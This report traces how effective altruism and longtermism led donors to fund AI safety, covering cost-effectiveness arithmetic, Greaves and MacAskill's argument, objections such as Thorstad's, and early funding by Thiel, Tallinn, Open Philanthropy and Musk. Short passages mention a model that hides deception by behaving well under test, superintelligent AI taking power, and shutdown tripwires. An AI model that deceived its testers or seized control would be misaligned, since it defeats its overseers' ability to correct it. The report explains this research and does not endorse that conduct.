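# Effective altruism, longtermism and the funding of AI safety

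## What are effective altruism, longtermism and AI safety?

Effective altruism is the idea of using evidence and reasoning to find and do what helps others most, and the movement based on that idea. The movement took shape between 2007 and 2011 among a few young people in American finance and a group of philosophers at Oxford, and at first it focused mostly on global poverty and disease. Some of its members later adopted longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. This led many of them to AI safety, which here means research and policy work aimed mainly at preventing catastrophe from advanced AI. Effective altruist donors paid for much of the early work in that field and remain among its largest funders.

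### Where the movement came from

The argument that drew in many effective altruists is much older than the movement. In November 1971, when nine million refugees from East Bengal were short of food and shelter, the philosopher Peter Singer wrote *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer, 1972) about what people in rich countries owed them. He argued that if we can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. Someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, even if their clothes get muddy. Few people would disagree, but the principle applies regardless of distance, so a stranger ten thousand miles away has the same claim to help as the child in the pond. It also applies when millions of others could help and don't. Singer concluded that giving to famine relief is a duty, and that it is wrong to spend the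 money on clothes we don't need.

A donor still has to decide where to send the money. Eight friends who worked in finance researched this question in their spare time. According to GiveWell's *Our Story*, they found little public information about which charities worked, and private foundations refused to share what they knew. In 2007 two of the friends, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and started GiveWell to do the research full time. The differences between charities turned out to be very large. The movement's introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, gives GiveWell's estimate that insecticide-treated bednets can save a child's life for about $5,500, while governments in countries like the US and UK will typically spend over $1 million to save one. GiveWell also incubated the Open Philanthropy Project, now called Coefficient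 Giving, which is the largest funder of AI safety.

At Oxford the emphasis was on how much to give. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, with Ord's wife Bernadette Young, launched Giving What We Can (GWWC) in November 2009 for people willing to pledge a good part of their income to cost-effective charities. Within a year, 64 people had joined and pledged a total of $21 million. The standard pledge is 10% of income, and 10,000 people have now taken it, according to *GWWC's 2026 strategy* (2026). In February 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd quietly started 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers. The name refers to the approximate number of hours in a working life.

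The two Oxford projects needed a charity so that they could hire staff, and the charity needed a name. At the time, the usual term for people like the founders was "super-hardcore do-gooder", which was at least half a joke. MacAskill (2019) recounts in *The Definition of Effective Altruism* that seventeen people voted in December 2011 and chose "Centre for Effective Altruism". *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way*, a critical history published by Quillette in 2023, lists the Alliance for Rational Compassion and the Big Visions Network among the losing options. The founders thought they were naming a legal entity that the public would never hear of.

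MacAskill later led the drafting of what is now the closest thing to an official definition. In his more precise version, effective altruism is the project of working out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources, and acting on the answer. "Good" means wellbeing, as a first approximation, and everyone's wellbeing counts equally.

MacAskill's definition of effective altruism leaves out Singer's duty to give, partly because 80% of the movement's leaders who answered a 2015 survey wanted it out, and partly because Giving What We Can had found that it won more pledges when it described giving as an opportunity rather than an obligation. Ordinary members seem closer to Singer. In a 2017 survey of 1,843 of them, a self-selected sample, 56.5% called effective altruism a duty or an obligation and 37.7% called it an opportunity.

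The definition also does not mention poverty or any other cause. A person could accept all of it and work on malaria, chicken welfare or AI.

### Choosing between causes

Effective altruists call this choice cause prioritisation. They compare problems by importance (how much good would come of solving the problem), neglectedness (how little money and labour already goes into it) and tractability (how much of it extra effort would solve). Coefficient Giving first created the framework, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns it into arithmetic. In simplified form:

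Good done per extra dollar = (good from solving the whole problem × share of it that doubling the spending would solve) ÷ current spending

Doubling the spending costs exactly as much as people already spend, which is why current spending goes on the bottom.

*Effective altruism in depth* compares pandemics with terrorism. Terrorism has killed around 500,000 people in the last 50 years, while COVID-19 killed over 21 million and HIV/AIDS over 40 million, so on deaths alone pandemics are about 120 times as important. The US spends around $280 billion a year on counterterrorism and $8 billion on preventing pandemics, which makes pandemics 35 times as neglected. Multiplying these ratios shows that an extra dollar does roughly 4,000 times as much good when spent on pandemics, provided that doubling either budget would solve the same share of its problem.

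Nobody knows whether it would, and tractability is usually the hardest of the three to estimate. The introduction gives examples of useful projects but no number for tractability. One example is 1DaySooner, a non-profit that signed up over 30,000 volunteers for trials in which doctors deliberately infect healthy people to test a vaccine.

The figure of 4,000 is not very reliable. Terrorism may kill few people because governments spend $280 billion a year to stop it. The $8 billion also leaves out a lot of ordinary medical research that helps against pandemics, a difficulty that 80,000 Hours acknowledges for problems in general. The result also depends on how broadly a problem is defined. "Malaria" will always look better than "global health" because it is one of the most promising parts of global health. Still, pandemics would come out well ahead even if the estimate were a hundred times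 too high, and the method is most useful when the gaps are this wide.

Sometimes the criteria conflict. Almost two thirds of the world's ill health results from ageing in some way, and very few institutes work on the causes of ageing, but many scientists think the problem is extremely hard. To assess long shots like this, effective altruists use expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A 10% chance of solving an entire problem then counts the same as solving a tenth of it for certain.

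AI safety seemed to score well on neglectedness. *What is effective altruism?*, an older version of the movement's introduction, estimated that a couple of hundred researchers were trying to keep advanced AI in line with human values, while tens of thousands were making AI more powerful. The current version puts the figures at a few thousand and hundreds of thousands or even millions, so the safety field has grown a great deal but is still far smaller. The importance of AI safety depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is and on whether people not yet born count.

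### Longtermism, catastrophic risk and existential risk

Longtermists say that future people count morally, and that there may be vastly more of them than there are people alive today. Ordinary longtermism holds only that improving the long-term future is *a* key moral priority, which leaves room for others. Strong longtermism, as described in Thornley's *Summary* of a paper by MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves, is the view that the most important thing about our actions is their effect on the far future. Greaves and MacAskill think that wide adoption of this view would change much of what we prioritise.

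A catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that harms people on a global scale. The threshold is a matter of convention. Baum (2009) reports in *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks* that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković put it at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) sets a much lower threshold, counting a risk from an advanced AI model as "catastrophic" if it could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. People who agree that AI poses a catastrophic risk may therefore have events of very different sizes in mind.

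*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. A nuclear war that killed most of humanity would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors eventually rebuilt, because the loss would not be permanent. An existential catastrophe could also happen without killing anyone, as in Bostrom's example of a stable world regime that permanently blocks further technological change.

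### Effective altruists, rationalists and AI safety researchers

Three overlapping groups of people appear throughout the history of AI safety, and a newcomer can easily take them for one.

Effective altruists share an aim, but many have nothing to do with AI. Brian Berkey, a professor at the Wharton School, read Singer at 18, lives frugally and gives the savings to GiveDirectly, a charity for the global poor. He thinks existential risks deserve the extra attention they now get but does not accept the ethics behind longtermism, according to *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time*, a feature in 34th Street Magazine, a University of Pennsylvania student publication.

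The rationalist community formed around LessWrong, an online forum about how to reason better, and the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky. Its members worried about AI before most effective altruists did. In a March 2023 article quoted by Quillette, Yudkowsky argued that if anyone builds a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth dies. Rationalism is about how to think and involves no commitment to give money away, but many rationalists embraced effective altruism early, and the two movements shared vocabulary from the start. Yudkowsky used the phrase "effective altruist" in 2007, four years before the Oxford vote. An even earlier page about "effective altruism", written in 2003, is on the wiki of SL4, an online forum for futurists. It describes the most effective altruism of all as work on the Singularity, the point at which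 machines overtake human intelligence.

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, organisations, funders and forums that work on catastrophic risk from AI, and most of them know one another. Its researchers are defined by their occupation, though some came to it through effective altruism or longtermism. When Hazem Hassan, a student at Penn, set out to join the university's effective altruism club, its former organisers had all graduated or taken leave "to do AI safety". Hassan had planned to become an entrepreneur and donate the income, but 34th Street Magazine reported that Hassan was considering the same move. Other researchers came from ordinary machine learning and have no particular views on charity. The institutions overlap as well. The people who formally endorsed MacAskill's definition of effective altruism include Karnofsky, Singer and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence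 Research Institute, an AI safety organisation with close ties to the rationalists.

### What AI safety researchers study

Much of the field concerns alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to further human values even when the systems are as capable as people or more so. Two lines of research give an idea of what this involves in practice. Both appear in a survey of the field by the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*

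One is interpretability. Suppose a company wants to know whether its model will deceive people. Testers can watch what the model does, but a model capable of deception might behave well during the test. Interpretability researchers therefore record the calculations the model performs between receiving a question and producing an answer, and try to work out which abstract features those calculations represent and what procedure the model is following. If they get this right, they can better predict, and perhaps change, how the model will act in untested situations.

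The other is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. It addresses a different difficulty, which is how a person can supervise a system that knows more than they do. One AI system gives an answer and a second, often a copy of the first, argues against it. The first defends the answer, the second responds, and a human judges who won. The hope is that a person who couldn't have checked the answer alone can still tell whether it holds up under criticism, and can use that verdict to train the system. Researchers can test such methods on subjects where the model knows more than the supervisor but less than an expert, and then ask the expert whether the supervisor got the behaviour they wanted. Such tests provide less evidence about subjects in which no human expert exists, which are the subjects that worry people most.

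AI ethics researchers mostly study systems already in use. They ask whether software treats some groups worse than others, who loses their privacy, whether artists agreed to let a company train on their work, what happens to the workers who process the data, and how much power ends up with a handful of firms. Well-known early work in the field, such as Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 study of commercial face-analysis software, looked at products on the market, while AI safety grew out of arguments about machines that nobody had yet built, such as those in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The two fields' methods sometimes overlap. Some kinds of discrimination depend on how a program reaches its decisions, so interpretability could help to find those as well. The fields have nonetheless long quarrelled over attention and money.

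Part of the dispute is over what "AI safety" means. In the wide sense, it is any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on biased software as well as runaway superintelligence. In the narrow sense, it mainly covers catastrophic risks from advanced systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many researchers would endorse the wide sense if asked, but often speak and act as if the narrow one were correct. They favor the wide sense because a field's boundaries affect who is heard as an expert and whose concerns reach policymakers. Their argument about what the term should mean is reasonable, but this report uses the narrow sense from here on because effective altruist donors who funded work on AI were mainly trying to prevent catastrophe.

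## Why did concern for future lives lead to AI?

The longtermist argument starts from how many people might live after us, and it has led many effective altruists to pay for research on AI. Philosophers developed the argument over about twenty years, and the earliest version had almost nothing to do with AI. It has both moral and factual premises, so a person can accept its ethics and doubt its forecasts, or the reverse.

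### From empty galaxies to AI

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that humanity loses more than 10 trillion potential lives for every second it delays settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. The estimate assumes that the supercluster contains roughly 10 trillion stars and that 10 billion people could live around each one.

Bostrom concluded from this that anyone who wants the greatest total wellbeing, as utilitarians do, should put safety before speed when developing technology. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny part of what is available, while extinction wastes all of it. He estimated that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The essay does not single out AI as a danger.

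Nick Beckstead, who took the argument further, already belonged to the effective altruism movement. Beckstead had been director of research at Giving What We Can, a summer analyst at GiveWell and a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism (Muehlhauser 2013, *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*). Beckstead's Rutgers University dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), argued that what matters most, in expectation, is the general path our descendants follow over millions of years or longer. Beckstead wrote in an outline of the project, *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, that if we significantly relax the argument's moral assumptions, the far future matters much less and health in poor countries becomes more pressing.

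In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at one in six. He put the risk from asteroids at one in a million, from nuclear war and climate change at about one in a thousand each, from engineered pandemics at about 3%, and from AI that does not share human values at one in ten, which is more than everything else combined. According to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Ord reached the one in ten by multiplying a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance that it would then lead to existential catastrophe. Both numbers are judgements. Ord warned readers, in a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, not to take the estimates as objective or precise, and offered them only as a guide to the right order of magnitude. He also thought that someone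 who put the risk from AI at one in a hundred should still treat it as a global priority.

*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) then compared spending on the far future with the best spending on the present, dollar for dollar. MacAskill wrote *What We Owe the Future* (2022) for general readers. According to a review in The Philosopher, it opens by asking the reader to imagine living every human life in order, from prehistory to the end of time, with nearly all of that experience still to come. The book defends only the weaker kind of longtermism and gives little space to AI takeover. But in a comment on Scott Alexander's *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022), MacAskill agreed with most people in the field that AI accounts for the large majority of existential risk.

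### Which premises are moral and which are factual

Three of the premises concern what matters and how to choose. The first is that a person's wellbeing counts the same whether they live now or in a million years. The second is that, other things being equal, it is better if more people have good lives, so extinction is a loss beyond the deaths it causes. The third is that we should choose the action with the highest expected value, even when its chance of success is small.

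The argument depends heavily on giving equal weight to people's wellbeing whenever they live. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest discount on future wellbeing would defeat it. At a discount of 1% a year, a person alive in a thousand years would count about one twenty-thousandth as much as a person today. Nearly all moral philosophers reject such discounts. Economists are more divided. In one survey of specialists, 38% agreed with a rate of zero.

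The other premises are factual claims: a very large number of people could live in the future, something could soon determine how that future goes, and people today can change the odds at a reasonable price.

Greaves and MacAskill give several estimates of how many people are still to come. If humanity stays on Earth and lasts about a million years, as a typical mammal species might, with 10 billion lives a century, the total is 100 trillion. Their main estimate is a trillion trillion, because it gives some weight to the possibilities that people will settle other planets and that software will be conscious. The largest scenarios contribute most to such an average. Even a 0.01% chance of settling the Milky Way adds more to the expected total than all the Earthbound scenarios combined.

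The size of the future matters to the argument only if what we do now can affect it. Most actions have effects that fade, or that nobody can predict after a few decades. Greaves and MacAskill therefore look for what they call persistent states, conditions that last for an extremely long time once the world enters them. Extinction is one, since humans would not evolve again. A world controlled by a superintelligent AI may be another, since such a system could copy itself, would not age, and could watch everybody. It might take power to pursue its own aims, or a dictator might use it to crush all opposition and then leave it in charge as a successor. This is why the argument led to AI rather than to causes such as better schools, whose benefits are real but much harder to trace over a thousand years.

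Greaves and MacAskill then estimate how many lives, or the equivalent in value, each $100 would save in expectation. The columns show three assumptions about how many people are still to come.

| Spending | 100 trillion people | A billion billion people | A trillion trillion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| Preventing pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
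| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Bednets, near-term effects only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

In the most cautious column, AI is the only one of the three risks on which spending beats bednets, but it also has the weakest evidence. Astronomers have counted asteroids, and NASA has records of what the search cost. Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence for AI. They assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1%, and that $1 billion of careful spending would remove at least 1% of that risk.

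### What a billion dollars might buy

A simpler example shows which numbers matter. Suppose that $1 billion spent on AI safety lowers the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000. About 8 billion people are alive. Leaving out everyone else:

Expected lives saved = 8 billion × 0.0001 = 800,000

Cost per life = $1 billion ÷ 800,000 = $1,250

The best global health charities save a life for about $5,000, so by this estimate AI safety saves four times as many lives per dollar, even without counting future people. Spending $1 billion on those charities would save 200,000 lives, or 0.0025% of the people alive. AI safety therefore saves more lives than bednets only if the same money lowers the risk by more than 0.0025 percentage points.

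When the calculation also includes the 100 trillion people who might live in the future if humanity stays on Earth, the same 0.01-point reduction saves 10 billion lives in expectation, at ten cents each. The break-even reduction drops from one in 40,000 to one in 500 million. People now alive make up less than a hundredth of one percent of the total, so leaving them out would hardly change the answer. With a trillion trillion future people, almost any reduction is enough to break even.

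Researchers can measure the effect of bednets by comparing deaths in places with and without them, but nobody can measure the 0.01 in this way, because we can't compare this century with and without the extra $1 billion. The cautious assumptions Greaves and MacAskill make for AI imply a reduction of 0.001 percentage points, a tenth of the figure used here. The cost is then $12,500 for each living person saved, which is more than it costs to save a life with bednets. If we keep their assumption that $1 billion averts 1% of catastrophes but use Ord's estimate of a one-in-ten risk, the reduction is 0.1 points and the cost falls to $125. So two respectable guesses about the level of risk give costs that differ by a factor of a hundred, one above the bednet benchmark and one below it.

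Counting future people makes the size of the guess matter less, provided that the money reduces the risk, but it does not make the guess more accurate. If the money increased the risk, for instance by speeding up a dangerous technology, counting the same 100 trillion people would make the estimated harm much larger.

### Objections to the argument

Some critics attack longtermism's ancestry, which they trace to eugenics. Philosophers have mostly gone after particular premises.

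Suppose someone can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a billion billion. Expected value favours the long shot, which saves a thousand times as many people in expectation, but choosing it almost certainly means that the thousand die and no one is saved. It seems at least permissible to save the thousand. Philosophers call a theory "fanatical" if it always favours the long shot once the prize is big enough, and Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

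They have two answers. One comes from work by Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. Most of us would trade a certain benefit for a vastly larger one that is very slightly less likely. If we repeat that kind of trade often enough, we end up with a minute chance of an enormous prize. To avoid fanaticism, we have to refuse at some step where the chance barely falls and the prize can be as large as we like, and that seems unreasonable too.

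Greaves and MacAskill also answer that the chances here aren't so small. A cyclist runs roughly a one-in-a-million risk of dying on a 35-mile ride, and nobody thinks wearing a helmet is fanatical. They estimate that spending $1 billion would have at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe. If that is roughly right, this is a decent reply for a government or a billionaire. A donor who gives $10,000 buys only about a one-in-ten-billion chance, and they accept that the case for such a donor is less clear.

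A different worry is that we have no idea what our actions will do in the long run. We may be in the same position as the medieval longtermists Greaves and MacAskill imagine, who would have known nothing of the coming scientific revolution and might have tried to improve the distant future by spreading Christianity, perhaps by force.

Some of this uncertainty cancels out. Any choice, even where to shop, changes who meets whom and so who is born centuries later, but we have no reason to expect the results to be better one way than the other. Funding AI safety has an intended effect, and Greaves and MacAskill think it too pessimistic to say that success is no more likely than making things worse. They also calculate how pessimistic someone would have to be to favor spending on bednets over AI. That person could assume, for example, that only 100 trillion people are to come, the risk of catastrophe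 is 0.001%, and $1 billion removes just 0.001% of that risk. Greaves and MacAskill call this combination unreasonable, while admitting that the issue is contentious. Their argument is a good reply to someone who thinks the effects are random, but it is weaker against the medieval example, because those longtermists would also have had an intended effect and been confident about it. Greaves and MacAskill list cluelessness among the weakest points of their case, along with fanaticism and the cost-effectiveness numbers.

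Others deny that merely possible people have any claim on us. Mogensen, in *What does the future ask of us?*, describes a common intuition called the asymmetry, which holds that we have strong reasons not to create a miserable person but no reason to create a happy one. On such a view, extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but people who are never born lose nothing. The calculation then excludes the 100 trillion future lives, and the cost returns to $1,250 a life.

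The risk from AI, unlike the risk from asteroids, gives longtermists a reply to this objection. In the takeover scenarios that worry Greaves and MacAskill, a very large population may exist whatever we do, and our choices affect how well those lives go. Most theories about the ethics of creating people agree that a good life is better than a bad one when somebody is going to live either way. But if an AI takes over for its own purposes, the later population might consist almost entirely of AIs, and the reply then depends on whether software can have a life that goes well or badly. The reply is easier to defend if a dictator takes over, because a dictator might want human followers.

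David Thorstad's objection is more awkward for longtermists because it grants them their ethics. Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, supposes that every century of human life has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then:

v × (1 − r) ÷ r

With a risk of 20% a century, this comes to only four centuries' worth of value, because humanity probably won't last long, but with a risk of 0.1% it comes to 999 centuries' worth.

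Suppose we now cut this century's risk by a tenth. That removes two percentage points if the risk is 20%, and a hundredth of a point if it is 0.1%. The benefit is a tenth of a century of human life in both cases, because when the risk is high there is more of it to remove but less future to save, and these effects cancel exactly. Even eliminating this century's risk would gain only one century. If we instead cut the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, the benefit is smaller when the risk is high. The same cut is worth a hundred times less at 20% than at 0.2%.

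Under Thorstad's model, with a 20% risk every century and 10 billion lives in each, spending $1 billion to cut this century's risk by 0.01 percentage points would save about 5 million lives in expectation, at $200 each. That is still cheaper than saving lives with bednets. But counting future lives now lowers the cost per life only about sixfold, compared with more than ten thousandfold when the example assumed 100 trillion future lives.

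Longtermists can answer this objection if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought humanity was passing through a "time of perils", in which our power has outgrown our wisdom, and that we would be fairly safe if we got through it. Thorstad calculates that if the 20% risk lasts for two centuries and then falls to 0.1%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries, or 160 if the risk falls to 0.01%. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the benefit falls back to a tenth of a century.

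The risk might fall this far, this soon if humanity grows more prudent and united, as Ord hopes. Thorstad thinks this explanation lacks detail, and estimates that uniting the world's large countries could make existential risk at most twenty times more important to whoever governs them, far too little to support the argument. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, richer societies spend more on safety because they have more to lose and less use for extra consumption. Thorstad thinks this is one of the best arguments available, but notes that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas longtermists mostly fear new technology.

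The remaining argument is that a well-behaved superintelligence might end the dangerous period by managing every other risk. Thorstad sets this possibility aside as too hard to settle in one paper, and an earlier version, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), likewise rejects only the arguments that do not appeal to AI. This is a large gap, since many of the people Thorstad is criticising expect AI to transform everything else. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that nobody should be confident that the risk will stay high. It quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of lasting a billion years. If there is a fair chance that the risk falls to almost nothing, the future is again enormous in expectation. Thorstad's argument does show that longtermists need this premise about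 falling risk, and that a high estimate of present risk does not help their case without it.

### The case from people now alive

Many people who worry about AI think the argument from future lives is unnecessary. In April 2022 Alexander, a blogger popular with rationalists and effective altruists, complained that effective altruists were introducing AI risk by asking people to care about their descendants in the year 30,000. He argued that anyone under about 50 had a simpler reason to care, because AI might kill them and everyone they knew. Longtermists and thoughtful people with no interest in the far future would nearly always support the same projects, he thought, because both wanted humanity to survive the next hundred years.

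Alexander backed this up with a rough calculation. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth as much as saving 7,000 living people, which would cost about $30 million through charities of the kind GiveWell recommends. Alexander thought that $30 million could probably reduce the risk by much more than one in a million. This threshold is close to the break-even point worked out earlier and is subject to the same doubt.

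MacAskill replied that the agreement was fragile. A person who cares only about the present generation might try to speed AI up, believing that it could make them immortal and that the danger is small by comparison. Bostrom had noted in 2003 that someone who counts only existing people has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the certainty that people will die of old age while they wait for better technology. MacAskill also worried that we might keep AI under control and then use it to lock in bad values. *Better Futures*, a series of essays he published in 2025, goes further and argues that avoiding catastrophe is not enough, because a future in which we survive could still fall far short of what is possible.

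Shulman and Thornley argue for reducing catastrophic risk on the basis of the benefits to people alive today. They think the longtermist argument leads to policies that voters would never accept. If the loss of future generations outweighs everything else, a government should raise taxes, cut pensions and medical care, and build sealed underground colonies to achieve tiny reductions in risk. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis avoids this problem, and US agencies already use it for things like road safety.

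Shulman and Thornley give the example of a ten-year package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, costing the United States less than $400 billion. They assume that it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Such an event would kill at least five in every nine people, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points, which across 330 million Americans comes to an expected 181,500 lives saved. The Department of Transportation's lowest figure for the value of saving a life is $7 million, based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk. At that figure, the lives saved are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the whole benefit arrives after ten years and discount it at 7% a year, the highest rate in official guidance, which leaves $646 billion.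 About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans already alive, and that part alone exceeds the cost.

They consider these assumptions conservative. Their best guess is a reduction of 0.5 points. If they combine that figure with a more typical value for a life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are over 20 times the cost. They also expect that a government following this method would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one, because the best measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and each further measure reduces the risk by less.

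This is a persuasive argument for public spending, but a weaker one for a donor who could give to a malaria charity instead. The package costs about $2.2 million for each American life it saves, which is good value compared with $7 million but terrible value compared with $5,000. Even counting all 5 billion potential victims worldwide, it costs about $80,000 a life. The AI part may do better, since Shulman and Thornley think it would cost at most $10 billion, and most of the rest goes on defence against pandemics. To match bednets, that $10 billion would have to lower the chance of extinction by 0.025 percentage points. Perhaps it would, but they do not estimate the effect of the AI spending separately.

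The sooner people expect advanced AI, the stronger the case for working on AI safety to protect people alive today. Ord estimated a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120, a forecast under which much of the danger would fall on people not yet born. Alexander relied on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052, within the expected lifetime of most adults. By February 2026, leaders of AI safety and existential risk work had a median guess of 2033 for the arrival of advanced AI, though people who think it is far off are less likely to take such jobs.

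An earlier date also matters to a government that discounts the future. Shulman and Thornley's $1.27 trillion is worth $646 billion today if it arrives in ten years. If it arrived in thirty, it would be worth about $167 billion today at the same discount rate, and the package would fail the test.

But an early arrival date for AI leaves less time for research on reducing the risk, and a donor who is sure of an early date may neglect work that takes years to produce results. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) stresses how uncertain the date remains. Training new researchers and building organisations may be most valuable if AI takes longer to arrive than people expect.

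## How did effective altruists come to fund AI safety?

The first donors to AI safety were a few technology investors in the 2000s, not effective altruists. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, declined for years to recommend funding the work, but changed his mind between 2013 and 2015. His opinion mattered a great deal because by then he was also advising Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, who were planning to give away most of a fortune of several billion dollars.

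### The first institutes and their donors

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to bring about advanced AI sooner. According to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, the Institute turned to countering the risks of AI in 2005, after its staff realised that a superintelligence might harm people or even wipe them out. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. At Oxford, Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005 to study existential risks of every kind.

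The investor Peter Thiel was MIRI's lead donor in its early years, when it was already warning about advanced AI. Yudkowsky introduced Thiel to the founders of DeepMind, the first company with the stated aim of building AI as general as human intelligence, and Thiel became its first investor.

Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, was another early supporter. In an exchange with Karnofsky published by GiveWell (2011), Tallinn said he would like tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that shut an AI down if it strays from expected behaviour. He conceded that it was hard to say what such tools were worth so far in advance, and Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his issue. Tallinn later helped to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute in Boston.

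As late as 2014, MIRI and FHI did almost all the AI safety work in the world and spent only $1.75 million between them, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017).

### Karnofsky's doubts

GiveWell's readers kept asking whether they should donate to the Singularity Institute. Karnofsky told them in a June 2010 post (GiveWell, 2010) that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. But he did not think the Institute was a good place to donate.

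Two years later Karnofsky explained why on LessWrong, where the Institute's supporters would see it. The Institute hoped to work out in advance a goal that a superintelligent machine could safely pursue. Karnofsky wrote that even if it built such a machine, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument that its goal was safe, switching the machine on would have a more than 90% chance of ending in disaster. He argued that a small mistake anywhere in the theory would be fatal, and that nobody could have tested the theory first.

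He also thought the Institute had overlooked a safer design. Google Maps scores the possible routes and displays the best one, which the user can take or ignore. Karnofsky called this kind of software a "tool". An "agent" does the same calculation and then acts on the result. Almost all existing software could run as a tool, so he expected very advanced AI could too, and that people could then use it to help solve the remaining safety problems. If he was right, the Institute was making matters worse by encouraging people to think about agents.

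Karnofsky's other complaints were about the Institute, which had few impressive achievements or endorsements. He thought that withholding money was probably better for its mission than donating. Some supporters told him the stakes were so high that even an infinitesimal chance of success would justify a donation. He rejected this argument and noted that leading figures at the Institute did too. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, read a draft and replied that, generally, either the complaints were correct or the Institute had not clearly answered them in writing.

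### Why he changed his mind

Karnofsky had known since 2007 about Bostrom's argument that reducing existential risk does the most good. He later changed his mind mainly about facts, in particular about what the experts thought. *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, which he wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2016, describes the change.

In 2012 he assumed that any topic this important must have experts, and that they ignored the Institute because they had good counterarguments and couldn't be bothered to publish them. His best guess was that the counterargument had to do with tools and agents. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked in machine learning. Their colleagues mostly had no particular reason for dismissing the risk. They weren't interested or were afraid of looking unserious.

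Karnofsky skimmed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before it came out in 2014. He thought it made much the same case as MIRI, only more carefully, so he expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it attracted a lot of praise. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem. The published criticisms seemed weak to Karnofsky, and he saw no AI researcher use his argument about tools. Meanwhile, he was learning more about the AI techniques that were popular at the time. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for its actions, seemed to make agents much easier to build than tools, and deep learning produced systems whose workings were very hard to inspect.

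A conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 convinced him that no academic field contained the relevant experts, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the problem than Bostrom and the staff of MIRI.

This inference is reasonable but also convenient, because a funder who believes it can discount the silence of everybody outside the small group already worried. Karnofsky saw the danger of an echo chamber. In early 2016 he and his colleagues asked to talk with 35 AI researchers they did not know well, making a special effort to reach sceptics, and 25 agreed. Most of those with a view were broadly supportive. But most of the 25 had not spent much time on the question, and a few well-known researchers who might have been strong critics declined to talk. The interviews are decent evidence that machine learning researchers had no decisive objection to the work, but much weaker evidence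 about whether the danger was real.

### Musk's $10 million

The Future of Life Institute, a new charity run by volunteers, had organised the Puerto Rico conference. Soon afterwards Elon Musk promised the charity $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, almost six times what the whole field had spent the previous year. Nearly 300 teams applied, and in July 2015 the charity chose 37 of them to share about $7 million (Kumar 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Three projects were about machines that learn what people want by watching them, and others dealt with the economy and the law. The awards included $136,000 for a study of how to keep AI weapons under human control and $1.5 million for a research centre run by Oxford and Cambridge, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*.

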